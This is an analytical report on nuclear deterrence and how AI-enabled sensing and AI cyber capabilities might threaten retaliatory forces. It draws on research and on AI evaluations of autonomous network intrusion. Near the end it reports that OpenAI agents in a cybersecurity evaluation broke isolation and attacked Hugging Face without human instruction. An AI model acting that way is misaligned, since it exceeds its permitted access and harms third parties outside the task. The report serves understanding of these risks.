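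These decisions fit the formula for the value of a first strike, in which an attacker facing catastrophic retaliation needs to be almost certain of disarming its enemy, but they do not show what Kennedy would have done if he had been certain. They do show that superiority can lead to a settlement instead of an attack, though in this case the stronger side had to make concessions.

### How rare are preemptive wars?

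Fear of being attacked has started few wars. In a 1995 article, the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and counted three as preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He argued that governments often hold back because a state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose support abroad.

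Israel had a large first-move advantage in 1967, and it destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground within hours. China's attack in Korea is harder to explain by the hope of escaping harm. China intervened as American-led forces approached its border, even though the United States could have used nuclear weapons against it and China could not have replied in kind.

Three out of 67 is less than 5 per cent, but one of the three was the First World War, so a rare kind of war can still do enormous harm. The count also leaves out crises in which a government came close to preempting and then stopped.

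The Office of Net Assessment report disputes the view that preemptive and preventive wars are rare. It argues that people forget such cases because they do not want to credit dictators with genuine fears or admit that democracies have planned to start wars. Its examples include Polish and French thinking about a preventive war against Hitler. That war never happened, so it does not add to Reiter's count, but it shows that a list of wars leaves out much of what governments considered and did not do. The report also finds preemptive and preventive wars hard to tell apart, because a leader who thinks war is inevitable within a decade may reason much like one who expects an attack tomorrow.

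### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

If a safer state can get what it wants by threats, its safety will affect the outcomes of crises more than the number of wars. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that states with nuclear superiority were more likely to win. The result held after he controlled for conventional strength and for how states select themselves into crises.

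Kroenig's explanation is that superiority increases a state's resolve, meaning the highest risk of disaster it will accept to prevail. Suppose a government would gain 10 by winning a crisis and nothing by backing down. If it would lose 90 in a nuclear war, it should stand firm as long as the risk of war is below 10 per cent. If superior forces would reduce that loss to 40, it can accept a risk of up to 20 per cent. Its rival knows this and so has more reason to give way.

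Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different conclusion in the same year. They studied more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state threatened force to make another state change its behaviour. Nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to succeed. They argued that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory and that using them would badly damage the user's own interests, so threats to use them are hard to believe. According to *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of recent books on nuclear weapons, their later work finds that nuclear superiority helps states to deter challenges but not to compel changes.

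The two findings partly concern different questions. A state can win a crisis by keeping what it already has. Kroenig counts this as a victory, but it is not a successful demand. Superiority might therefore help defenders more than aggressors.

Selection could also distort either result. Suppose a weaker state has ten disputes with a state that has nuclear superiority. If it quietly gives way in the eight it cares least about, only the other two become crises, and it may well stand firm in both. Anyone who counted only crises would conclude that superiority does not work, although it worked in eight of the ten disputes. Kroenig tried to correct for selection, but a concession made before a crisis begins often leaves no record.

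Bell and Macdonald, in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, think that scholars disagree partly because they group very different events together. Lists of nuclear crises commonly include the Angolan war and a 1970 dispute over a submarine base in Cuba alongside the Cuban missile crisis. Bell and Macdonald sort crises by whether either side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and by how well leaders can control escalation. An unequal nuclear balance strengthens that incentive for both the weaker and the stronger state. Superiority should therefore matter only in some crises, and an average across crises will depend heavily on which ones a researcher includes.

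Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller studied conflict in general rather than crises. An earlier analysis had implied that two nuclear-armed states were millions of times less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states. In 2015 Bell and Miller used different statistical methods and found that such pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war. They also found that pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons, and so was safe from nuclear retaliation, had more low-level conflict but not more wars. They attribute the extra conflict to the wider interests that states pursue once they have nuclear weapons, not to states using those weapons as a shield while attacking stronger opponents.

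### The stability-instability paradox

Two rival states may also fight more when both are safe from a nuclear first strike. According to the stability-instability paradox, rivals with secure second-strike forces do not expect a small war to become a nuclear one, so they are freer to start small wars. The strategist Basil Liddell Hart described the idea in 1956, and Glenn Snyder developed it in 1965. The US National Security Council draft of 1954 had already warned that once the Soviet Union had plenty of nuclear weapons, the communist powers would probably step up local expansion wherever they saw little risk of general war.

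*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) models the argument formally. In an invented example based on the model, two states dispute territory worth 100, of which State A holds 40. Each side would lose 10 by fighting a conventional war, whoever won, and A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning all the territory. War is therefore worth 50 to A and 30 to B. On these figures alone, A should attack, because 50 is more than the 40 it already holds.

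Now suppose that losing a nuclear war is worth minus 500 to either side, and that B has a 95 per cent chance of disarming A if it strikes first. A first strike is then worth about 70 to B (95 minus 5 per cent of 500), which is more than the 30 it expects from a conventional war. B would therefore launch a nuclear strike as soon as fighting began. A can foresee this, so it stays at peace and keeps its 40. If A then protects its weapons well enough to cut B's chance of success to 60 per cent, a first strike is worth minus 140 to B. B would rather fight a conventional war, so A can now start one without provoking a nuclear strike.

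In this model, B's ability to strike first prevents a war. If safety from retaliation invited attack, we would expect that ability to cause one. B does not attack in peacetime because, in the equilibrium that Kroenig and Trager study, states decide whether to use nuclear weapons only after conventional fighting has begun. They acknowledge that other models give the opposite result, including some in which a nuclear advantage makes a state more aggressive.

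To test the paradox, Kroenig and Trager used data on every pair of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992, counting each pair once per year for a total of 624 observations. Their main measure treats a pair as stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland and unstable if one could not. They counted the militarised disputes between these states, which range from threats of force to war.

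| | Stable pairs | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 306 | 318 |
| Share with a militarised dispute | 10% | 4% |
| Estimated yearly chance of a dispute, other factors held at their averages | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate | almost 0 to 3.4% | almost 0 to 0.4% |

The estimates imply a 952 per cent increase in the chance of a dispute, but both probabilities are very small and their confidence intervals overlap widely. The raw difference between 10 and 4 per cent is easier to interpret. Even that is less certain than it would be with 624 independent observations, because nine countries can form only 36 pairs and the same rivals appear year after year.

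Rivals that expect to fight may also build better nuclear forces, in which case conflict would lead to stability rather than the reverse. To test for this, Kroenig and Trager used the two states' overall power to estimate each pair's likelihood of becoming stable. After they adjusted for that likelihood, the increase in disputes was still about 400 per cent. The relationship also remained when they removed the American-Soviet and Indian-Pakistani pairs. Neither check rules out the possibility, since we can't tell from a state's overall power whom it expects to fight. The model also leaves out alliances.

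In an unstable pair, at least one state was safe from nuclear retaliation against its homeland because the other lacked the means to carry it out. Such pairs had fewer disputes. Perhaps the safe state had no wish to attack, or perhaps the exposed one gave way before a dispute began, but the data do not show which.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and in 1999 they fought a war at Kargil, in Kashmir. It is the only war between two nuclear-armed states in the Correlates of War, the standard dataset of wars. *Just Like Yesterday?* cites Bell's argument that a stronger nuclear posture emboldened Pakistan. India fought back but did not widen the war, probably in part because it feared nuclear use. Pakistan eventually withdrew, probably more because of diplomatic isolation and Indian success on the battlefield than because of nuclear danger.

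The fighting in May 2025 covered a wider area. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. Both countries used aircraft, missiles and drones over the next few days, and India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan before a ceasefire on 10 May. Neither side launched a ground invasion.

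Both episodes fit the paradox, since each government used force in the belief that it could keep the conflict below the nuclear threshold. But they also fit another explanation. Pakistan has a weaker conventional army than India and relies on the threat of using nuclear weapons early. If that threat lets it take risks that would otherwise be too dangerous, the violence is encouraged by the danger of escalation and not, as in the paradox, by the lack of it. India and Pakistan had also fought wars in 1947, 1965 and 1971, before either had a nuclear arsenal, so nuclear weapons may have limited the later fighting more than they caused it.

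### Did mutual vulnerability end competition?

Some scholars in the late Cold War argued that secure second-strike forces had caused a "nuclear revolution". If neither side can win a nuclear war, neither gains much from a larger arsenal, more allies or strategic territory, and a declining state has less reason to launch a preventive war. This theory predicts that the superpowers would compete less once both were vulnerable to retaliation.

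Two books from 2020 argue that they did not. Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* point to decades of arms racing and efforts to target the other side's nuclear forces. *Just Like Yesterday?* explains that Green, Lieber and Press attribute this behaviour to the risk that a secure force may not stay secure, rather than to foolish leaders or self-interested bureaucracies. They argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons can expose such a force, so states compete to escape vulnerability themselves or to keep a rival from escaping it. Green adds that a state can benefit from competition without a war, for example by forcing its rival to divert resources or making its own promises to allies more believable.

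Lieber and Press also argue that a small, vulnerable arsenal discourages attack in peacetime but invites it once war begins. The Soviet force of the 1950s made an American attack less likely in peacetime, because a few bombs might have got through. If war had started, the same force would have been an urgent target, and the Soviet Union would have suffered far more damage. This helps explain why the United States did not attack in peacetime even though its war plans called for massive strikes on Soviet nuclear forces.

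These critics accept that nuclear weapons have made major war between nuclear powers less likely. *Just Like Yesterday?* objects that the critics' own arguments make this hard to explain. If arsenals are vulnerable and competition is intense, nuclear powers should fight each other more often. Other causes, such as trade, changing norms or international institutions, might explain the peace.

The review's answer is that leaders fear inadvertent escalation, in which accidents, false alarms or unauthorised launches lead to a nuclear war that no government intended. A leader may therefore be afraid to start a conventional war even when sure that neither government wants a nuclear one. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the United States went ahead with a previously scheduled missile test. Kennedy was repeatedly surprised by what his own forces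 were doing.

Green doubts that this can support a lasting peace. He asks why deterrence would be safe in ordinary times if leaders or their organisations are irrational enough to stumble into nuclear war. *Just Like Yesterday?* replies that the danger is low in peacetime, when weapons are off alert and leaders pay little attention to operational details, and rises as forces prepare to fight. This would explain why nuclear powers compete hard for years and then become cautious in a crisis. It might also explain Kargil, where the remote location and India's tight control of its weapons kept the risk low.

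The reply is plausible but hard to disprove, because scholars usually judge how much leaders feared escalation after they know whether a war took place. It also applies only if the other side has weapons that might go off. A government that believed it could destroy or disable all of them would have less reason to be cautious in this way. No government has yet been in that position against a nuclear-armed rival.

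## Could AI-enabled sensing find every weapon a rival would retaliate with?

A government that wants to disarm a nuclear rival first has to find its weapons. Silos and airfields are fixed, and satellites can probably detect any submarine in port or on the surface. Missile submarines on patrol and mobile launchers on land are harder to find.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. Software trained on photographs of launchers can sort new images much faster than people can. It can also point a satellite or drone back at a possible launcher before the launcher moves far, and combine readings from several sensors when each reading is too weak to mean much alone.

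Suppose a sonar array and a magnetic detector each detect 70 per cent of passing submarines, each give a false alarm on one look in 1,000, and make unrelated errors. If the operators act only when both sensors respond, false alarms fall to one look in a million, but the pair catches only 49 per cent of submarines. If they act when either responds, they catch 91 per cent but get about twice as many false alarms as with one sensor. Software that compares the raw data from both sensors can do better than either rule, because it keeps faint signals that each sensor alone would discard. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that comparing raw data requires sending far more of it over communication links, which an enemy can disrupt.

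### Detecting submarines

Sound travels much further through seawater than radar or light does, so navies hunt submarines mainly with sonar. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the hunter's position. Stefanick finds that the range of passive sonar appears to be shrinking despite better signal processing, as submarines get quieter and the oceans noisier. Nuclear submarines have such trouble detecting one another that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

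Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined AI, quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve submarine detection. He expects the improvement to be gradual. Peck (2026), in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, reports that the US Navy has already tried this during the multinational Rim of the Pacific exercise.

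False alarms limit what better processing can do. A detector sensitive enough to catch a faint signal will also respond to noise, and a wide search can involve millions of readings an hour. Even at one million an hour, if one reading in 10,000 is a false alarm, operators get 2,400 false alarms a day. If AI cuts the rate tenfold, they still get 240 a day, in waters that may hold fewer than ten missile submarines. Tracking software joins successive contacts into a path, but false contacts can also form convincing paths. According to Stefanick, when false alarms become dense enough, the software can lose its real targets, however much computing power it has.

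Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it works even against a silent submarine. But the submarine can usually detect the pulse from much further away than the hunter can detect the echo, which gives the captain time to leave.

A submarine's steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, but the distortion weakens with the cube of distance. A sensor 1,000 times as sensitive would therefore detect the hull from only ten times as far away, and natural variations in the field would cancel part of that gain. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, suggests that AI might help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. The paper reports promising research but no confirmed breakthrough.

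Satellite radar can sometimes detect the faint traces that a submarine's wake leaves on the surface. These traces are weaker when the submarine moves slowly and stays deep, and Stefanick finds no evidence that radar can reliably search the open ocean this way. Blue-green laser light travels further through seawater than radar does, but still not far. If the light loses half its strength every 20 metres, about a thousandth of it remains after a round trip to a submarine 100 metres down, and about a millionth after a round trip to one at 200 metres.

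Underwater drones could carry sensors closer to their targets, but each would cover only a small area. If a drone could detect a submarine within 2 kilometres, it would cover about 12.6 square kilometres, so watching 30 million square kilometres at once would take about 2.4 million drones. Most drones also lack the speed and endurance to follow a nuclear submarine, and they risk revealing themselves whenever they communicate. In O'Connor (2026), *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution attributes the limits on drones' range, speed and communications to basic physics. Boeing's Orca, a very large underwater drone for the US Navy, is about five years late.

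Fixed networks in narrower seas are more practical. Graham and Singer describe a Chinese project called Transparent Ocean, which is meant to link sensors in five layers, from the seabed to space, across the western Pacific. It could make those waters dangerous for American attack submarines. It threatens American missile submarines less, because their missiles can fly thousands of miles, which lets the submarines patrol elsewhere.

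### Finding a submarine and keeping hold of it

A ship that sweeps an area strip by strip will find any stationary object there within a known time, T. A submarine, however, may move into a strip that the ship has already swept. In the simplest model, the submarine moves at random and the sensor never makes a mistake within its range. The chance of having found the submarine after time t is then

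1 − e^(−t/T)

This comes to 63 per cent after the time needed for one full sweep, 95 per cent after three times as long and 99 per cent after 4.6 times as long, and it never reaches 100. If ten submarines are at sea, a search long enough to give a 99 per cent chance of finding each one gives only a 90 per cent chance of finding all ten. The hunters must also track each submarine they find until they have found the last one.

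A navy can avoid much of this search by following each submarine from the moment it leaves port, as the United States did during the Cold War. The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green argue that the American navy tracked Soviet submarines better than most people realise, particularly from the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet whom Stefanick quotes, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

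This history is the best evidence that a submarine force can become vulnerable when its owner is slow to adapt. But Winter-Levy thinks that even then the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal. Jeremiah's claim also covered only submarines, and the Soviet Union had many missiles on land.

Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage. Passive sonar shows the direction of a sound but little about its distance, so a hunter that relies on it must be quieter and faster than its target to follow it for long. Newer Russian submarines are nearly as quiet as American ones, and Chinese ones are improving. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, and 50 in its whole navy in 2022.

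Russia and China also keep most of their missile submarines in "bastions", seas near home that they can defend with aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors. A hunter has much less water to search in a bastion than in an open ocean, but the defenders are also searching for the hunter. If an American submarine has a 10 per cent chance each day of finding its target, and Russian sensors have the same chance of detecting the American submarine, each side is equally likely to succeed first. If Russia adds enough sensors to raise its chance to 30 per cent a day, it will detect the hunter first about three times in four. A missile submarine that may be followed can also lead the hunter past friendly sensors, a practice that Cold War analysts called delousing.

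Stefanick therefore expects new sensors to protect missile submarines sooner than they threaten them. Equipment is easier to install and maintain near home than off an enemy's coast. His argument is strongest for Russia and China, whose submarines stay close to their own shores. American submarines instead rely on the size of the ocean to hide them, which is probably better protection for as long as it works.

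### Mobile launchers

Cameras and radar work much better through air than through water, so launchers on land are easier to detect than submarines. Governments also know what to look for. China, for example, parades its launchers through Beijing, and anyone can look up their pictures, weight and speed. Winter-Levy calls the search a classic pattern-recognition problem and thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bombard.

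A sighting soon goes out of date, however. If a launcher can drive at speed v for time t before a weapon arrives, it could be anywhere in an area of

π(vt)²

At 50 km/h, a launcher can travel 12.5 kilometres in 15 minutes, so an attacker would have to cover about 490 square kilometres. In 2 minutes it can travel only 1.7 kilometres, which reduces the area to about 9 square kilometres. Cutting the delay by a factor of 7.5 cuts the area by a factor of 56. AI can shorten the time analysts need to recognise a launcher and pass on its position, but not the flight time of a missile, which can be as long as 30 minutes for one fired from another continent. An attacker would need weapons close by, or sensors that kept the launcher in view while the weapon was in flight.

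The circle overstates the area, because heavy vehicles mostly keep to roads and cannot freely cross rivers or mountains. But the same geometry also helps the defender, because the area nearly doubles if the launcher can drive at 70 km/h instead of 50. If better armour lets the launcher survive an explosion at half the previous distance, each warhead covers only a quarter of the area, and the attacker needs about four times as many warheads.

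Other countermeasures are cheap. Crews can hide in tunnels or under bridges or netting, and move in short bursts when they expect poor coverage. In a crisis, a state could also attack satellites to open gaps in surveillance. Lalwani, drawing on work by physicist Thomas MacDonald, mentions decoy vehicles built to look and behave like launchers. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 300 decoys, and an attacker's software correctly identifies 95 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 10 per cent of the decoys for real ones. The attacker has 125 targets and still misses five launchers. To miss only one, it might have to treat half the decoys as real, and so have 249 targets.

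A launcher in its garrison has none of these protections, so the danger is greatest in a surprise attack, before launchers have dispersed. AI that helped an attacker watch garrisons and access roads would increase that danger.

### How far has concealment eroded?

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case that retaliatory forces were becoming more vulnerable in their 2017 article *The New Era of Counterforce*. They argued that accurate weapons had made hardened silos much easier to destroy, and that sensors had spread to more kinds of aircraft and satellite, picked up more kinds of signal, kept watch for longer, resolved finer detail and transmitted data faster. AI was not essential to their argument, so the trend they described would matter even if AI proved disappointing.

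A year later, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn published a RAND report on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. They held workshops with experts, who disagreed about whether AI would ever be good enough to track an opponent's mobile forces. Of those who doubted it, some thought the task was too hard, and others thought an opponent could deceive any such system.

Experts still disagree in 2026. The *Introduction* to the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable warns that plentiful sensors, AI processing and precise conventional weapons may together put mobile nuclear forces at risk, but adds that states may be able to use the same technologies to restore the balance. David Stupples, an engineer at City St George's, University of London, goes further, writing that the ocean is becoming transparent to machines. Sanchez, however, considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely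 in the coming decades, and Stefanick expects them to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent, but only "for now".

Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* reports on a Chinese defence-industry study of how AI might help to hunt submarines. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it is a submarine's chance of escaping an attack, and a navy has to find a submarine before it can attack it. Even if the figure applied to every missile submarine on patrol, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one in a force of ten escaped.

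The most serious challenge to the optimists is that AI could speed up research. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. Navies would then see a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve missile submarines in the new class the United States is building went on its first patrol. Forecasts that look 20 years ahead on the basis of known sensors would be of little use.

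This is a thought experiment, and faster research would also help those who design quieter submarines and better decoys. It would not change how quickly a magnetic field weakens with distance. New sensors also have to be deployed at sea in large numbers, which takes years and is hard to hide. But software that gets more out of existing recordings could improve within weeks, and Winter-Levy warns that a rival might not know that anything had changed. The optimists' case is therefore stronger against new kinds of sensor than against a sudden improvement in processing, although no processing can recover a signal that the sensors never picked up.

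On present evidence, AI threatens mobile launchers more than it threatens submarines, and American submarines are the hardest targets. A country with few submarines at sea and most of its launchers in garrison is most at risk.

### Why 99 per cent is not enough

Suppose an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and each result is independent. The chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The table gives this chance for other cases.

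| Chance of destroying each weapon | Against 10 weapons | Against 100 weapons | Against 300 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100 weapons, the attacker would need a 99.95 per cent chance against each. It would have to find each weapon, identify it correctly, hit it before it moved and do enough damage, so each of those steps would have to be even more reliable. A single surviving weapon might be a submarine with all its warheads aboard.

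The results of a real attack would not be independent, because the attacker would probably use the same software, satellites and intelligence against every target. A system might work perfectly nine times out of ten but, the tenth time, have a flaw that gives every weapon a 10 per cent chance of surviving, such as an inability to recognise a type of decoy that was missing from its training data. On average, this system also destroys 99 per cent of weapons, but its chance of destroying all of them is about 90 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the results were independent. When it fails, about ten weapons survive.

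Shared errors can therefore make complete success more likely and failure much worse. They also make the odds very hard to estimate. In this example, the chance of complete success depends almost entirely on whether the flaw exists. If the chance of a flaw is 30 per cent instead of 10, the chance of complete success falls to 70 per cent. The attacker has no good way of knowing whether the flaw exists, because even thousands of successful trials would reveal nothing about a decoy that the enemy had never shown.

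Some strategists think a first strike should not be judged by whether it destroys every weapon. Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute between those who regard any nuclear retaliation as intolerable and advocates of damage limitation, who see a great difference between losing two American cities and losing 20. American policy has long followed damage limitation. Studying sensors cannot settle the dispute, because it depends on how much damage a government will accept and what it hopes to gain or avoid.

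How many weapons sensing would have to find also depends on why a government might attack. An opportunist that could stay at peace would need to be almost sure of destroying every weapon. A government that believes war is coming anyway might settle for much less, because it would rather be hit by a few weapons than by many. In the example based on Canavan's model, a state that gained the ability to destroy most of its rival's hidden warheads became much more willing to strike first, even though some would survive. Better sensing can therefore weaken first-strike stability well before it makes a disarming attack possible.

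### What would a leader need to know?

Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She doubts that the president would accept this without question, or that believing it would be enough to make him order an attack.

The president would need a reliable count of the rival's weapons. Finding 100 launchers would not prove that there were no more, and Stefanick lists reliable knowledge of the number of targets among the conditions for good tracking. The president would also have to believe that the system had identified every decoy. Geist argues that AI could help states design better deceptions, which might offset the advantage of better sensing. The attacking forces would then have to hit submarines, launchers, silos and bombers at nearly the same time, without ever having rehearsed against the real targets.

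An attacker could test parts of the system in peacetime, for instance by predicting where a submarine will surface and checking whether it does. But showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 2,000 attempts takes about 6,000 independent trials without a failure, and submarines surface far too rarely to provide that many. A country that suspects surveillance may also let its rival watch a peacetime routine that it plans to abandon in a war.

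These obstacles would stop a careful leader, but a frightened or overconfident one might still believe the system had found every weapon, and attack. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that leaders under stress are prone to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement. AI systems often present wrong answers with great confidence. A map with a precise mark for every launcher could look more certain than an analyst's report full of caveats, even if both relied on the same evidence.

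### The fear of being found

The rival also has to estimate how good the system is, and it knows even less because it cannot inspect the software. Its planners have good reason to assume the worst. Geist and Lohn pointed out in 2018 that a system for tracking nuclear forces could be destabilising merely because an opponent thought it worked.

Suppose a country wants 20 warheads to survive a rival's attack. If it expects the rival to find and destroy half of its force, it needs 40. If it fears losing 90 per cent, it needs 200, and if it fears 95 per cent, it needs 400. If the rival could destroy only half, 200 of those 400 warheads would survive, ten times as many as the country wanted. The rival might take the larger arsenal as evidence of hostile plans.

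Building more weapons is at least slow. Winter-Levy also worries about responses that take less time. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents. Submarines that communicate less are harder to find, but this also makes them harder to restrain. Giving junior commanders the authority to fire protects against the loss of the leaders but makes an unauthorised launch more likely. A country might also adopt launch on warning, which risks a launch in response to a false alarm.

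A navy can cause the same fear unintentionally. Chinese attack submarines and missile submarines share some waters, and in a conventional war over Taiwan the United States would want to hunt the attack submarines. Chinese leaders might be unable to tell this from an attempt to destroy their ability to retaliate. Stefanick cites a study of the Chinese force by David Logan, who suggests that the United States might have to limit its anti-submarine operations to reduce the risk of nuclear use. This would give up some of its conventional advantage, and the American navy would have to decide how much before it knew how well its sensors worked.

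## Does AI help the cyber attacker or the defender, and could a cyber attack prevent retaliation?

An attacker that cannot find every submarine and mobile launcher might try to stop the order to fire from reaching them. That order and warnings of an attack both travel through computers, and AI systems have become much better at breaking into computers. They have also become better at finding the flaws that let intruders in, which helps defenders fix those flaws.

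### Why more effort first helps the attacker

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when an attacker and a defender both invest more. In their models, the extra spending favours the attacker up to a point and the defender after that, so the balance depends on how much the two sides spend as well as on the ratio between their budgets.

Suppose an invader can attack a border at any of ten places, can fit only one division into each, and needs twice the defender's strength to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one division, the invader gets 0.8 of a division across the border. With two divisions each, 1.2 get across. With five each, none do, because the defender has half a division at each place, which is enough to stop a full one.

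Software flaws follow the same pattern. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers and users do not know about, so nobody has repaired it. Suppose a system contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds and fixes D, and the two search independently. On average, the number of flaws the attacker can use is

A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws, the attacker finds an average of 0.9 that the defender hasn't fixed if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, and 0.9 again if each finds nine. At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker flaws it can use. Later, the defender has fixed nearly everything the attacker can find.

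One usable flaw may be enough to get in. If each side finds each of the ten flaws with probability x, the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | Just under 10% |

These figures are only an illustration. In practice, organisations install repairs slowly, old systems may never get any, and people give their passwords to impostors. Slow repair alone can undo the defender's gains. If both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws but the defender has installed repairs for only four-fifths of those it found, the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw rises from just under 10 per cent to about 90 per cent. With 1,000 flaws instead of ten, the attacker would almost certainly have a usable one even if both sides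 found 99 per cent and the defender repaired all it found. Both would have to find about 99.99 per cent to bring the attacker's chance back below 10 per cent.

AI tools might lead the two sides to find the same flaws more often, which would help the defender. Suppose a system has ten flaws and each side has an even chance of finding each one. If the defender has already fixed, on average, three-quarters of the flaws the attacker finds instead of half, the chance that the attacker finds a usable flaw falls from 94 to 74 per cent. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automated discovery could help either side in the short run. They expect it to favour the defender in the long run, provided that the defender can find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

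Garfinkel and Dafoe do not expect every contest to end this way. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and a fifth of the interceptors miss, two missiles out of ten get through, or 20 out of 100, so more weapons on both sides mean more hits. They think defensive drones might do better, because drones can hover, coordinate and attack several intruders in turn, but they consider this far from certain.

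### How good is AI at breaking in?

In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If an attacker and a defender each had an independent 77 per cent chance of finding each of ten flaws, the attacker would still have an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one that the defender had missed. At that level, further improvements to both sides' tools would help the defender more than the attacker. Outside a competition, nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so a defender cannot tell how close it is to finding them all.

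The same report, published in February, judged that AI could not yet carry out a whole cyber attack by itself. Later results have made that judgement out of date. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete reliably, based on how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that two newer models had exceeded the trend. Those models could also take over small simulated company networks, although the networks had no defenders.

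AISI then built a harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

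Real products are harder to break into. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested models on real software and hardware in which it had planted no flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

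AI agents have also broken into a real company without a human ordering it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

### Who gains more from it?

Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, thinks AI has so far helped defenders on balance, because software can watch a large network continuously and respond at once. He thinks this could change, partly because the most capable models are expensive to run. If thoroughly checking a program costs $1,000, an organisation with 10,000 programs needs $10 million to check them all, while an attacker can pick 50 and spend $50,000. Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools, because a failed break-in may have few consequences for them, whereas a defensive system that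 shuts down a hospital's network by mistake does real harm.

The argument about cost is weaker for software that many organisations share. One search for flaws in a common operating system can protect everyone who uses it, so the users can share the cost. The argument is stronger for software that only one military uses, which probably includes much of a nuclear command system.

Defenders gain a lot if they get the best tools first. In the ten-flaw example, the attacker has a 40 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw if the defender finds 90 per cent of flaws and the attacker finds 50 per cent. With those figures reversed, the attacker's chance is over 99 per cent. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that when the AI company Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it also launched an effort costing more than $100 million to secure critical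 software. Anthropic expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a comparable model. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI came close within weeks. On a simulated attack that no model before Mythos had completed, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two runs out of ten and Mythos in three.

Attackers may soon be able to download models as capable as today's best, which no company could monitor. In 2025, AISI found that models anyone can download were six to ten months behind the leading ones. It later found a smaller gap, but warned that downloadable models might not match the latest jumps in capability.

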